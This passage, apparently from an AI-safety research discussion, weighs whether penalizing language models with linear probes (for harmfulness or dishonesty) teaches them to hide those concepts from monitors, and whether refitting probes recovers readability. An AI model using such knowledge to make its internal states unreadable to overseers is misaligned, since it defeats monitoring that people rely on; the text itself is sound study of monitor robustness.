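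Even if the commenter is right about each round, the risk accumulates. If each refit has a 5% chance of losing the concept for good, the chance of losing it over ten refits is about 40%. The chance per refit probably also rises once the easy linear encodings are gone, unless the model has by then found a harmless solution and no longer needs another encoding. Both sides are predicting what training would do, and the experiments so far support each of them in different conditions.

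Nanda's worry came true in the 12-block toy network, where the task required the penalized information and even a newly trained linear probe could barely detect it at the penalized layer. Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial training, in which the adversary also learned at every step, had a similar but milder effect.

The ETH group's experiments with continuously updated probes suggest the opposite, since harmfulness stayed readable even as harmful answers became rarer. Dishonesty also stayed readable in Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model that the group penalized at 16 layers at once. The models became more honest on a test that pressures them to contradict their own beliefs.

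Readability may have survived because of how the group refitted its probes. The penalty acted only on answers that the model had just written, while each refit used the same 750 harmful and 750 benign answers. The constant shift that defeated the frozen probes also shifts the activations for these fixed answers, so the next refit moves the boundary with them. Once the model writes harmless answers, there is little left to penalize, and the model can keep representing the harmful answers in the fixed set as before. However, refitting on the fixed set never trains the probe on new kinds of harmful answers that the model has learned to write.

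Two other results suggest that refitting often matters less than either side of the dispute expects. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports in an appendix that retraining the probes during reinforcement learning had little effect on the outcomes. The probe score was part of the reward in that work, so the result doesn't cover a penalty whose gradient passes through the probe. Fel and colleagues found that new linear probes recovered the concept in most of their settings, which included several ways of training on the model's internals.

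Training can still destroy readable information without visibly damaging the model's language. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* tried pulling activations toward a reconstruction made from what a probe could recover. At every strength tested, this removed information that probes had been able to read, while the model predicted text as well as before. The objective differs from a score penalty, so the result supports only the general possibility that Nanda describes.

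Refitting a probe only to monitor a model keeps the new probe's score out of training, and is often necessary. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a coding reward lowered a frozen probe's performance from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. Wehner and Fritz conclude that held-out groups of probes add little where developers can retrain probes. That advice suits a developer who only wants to monitor the model. A developer who uses the refitted probes to decide which checkpoint to keep or which direction to ablate next is selecting on them again, and needs another detector to check the result.
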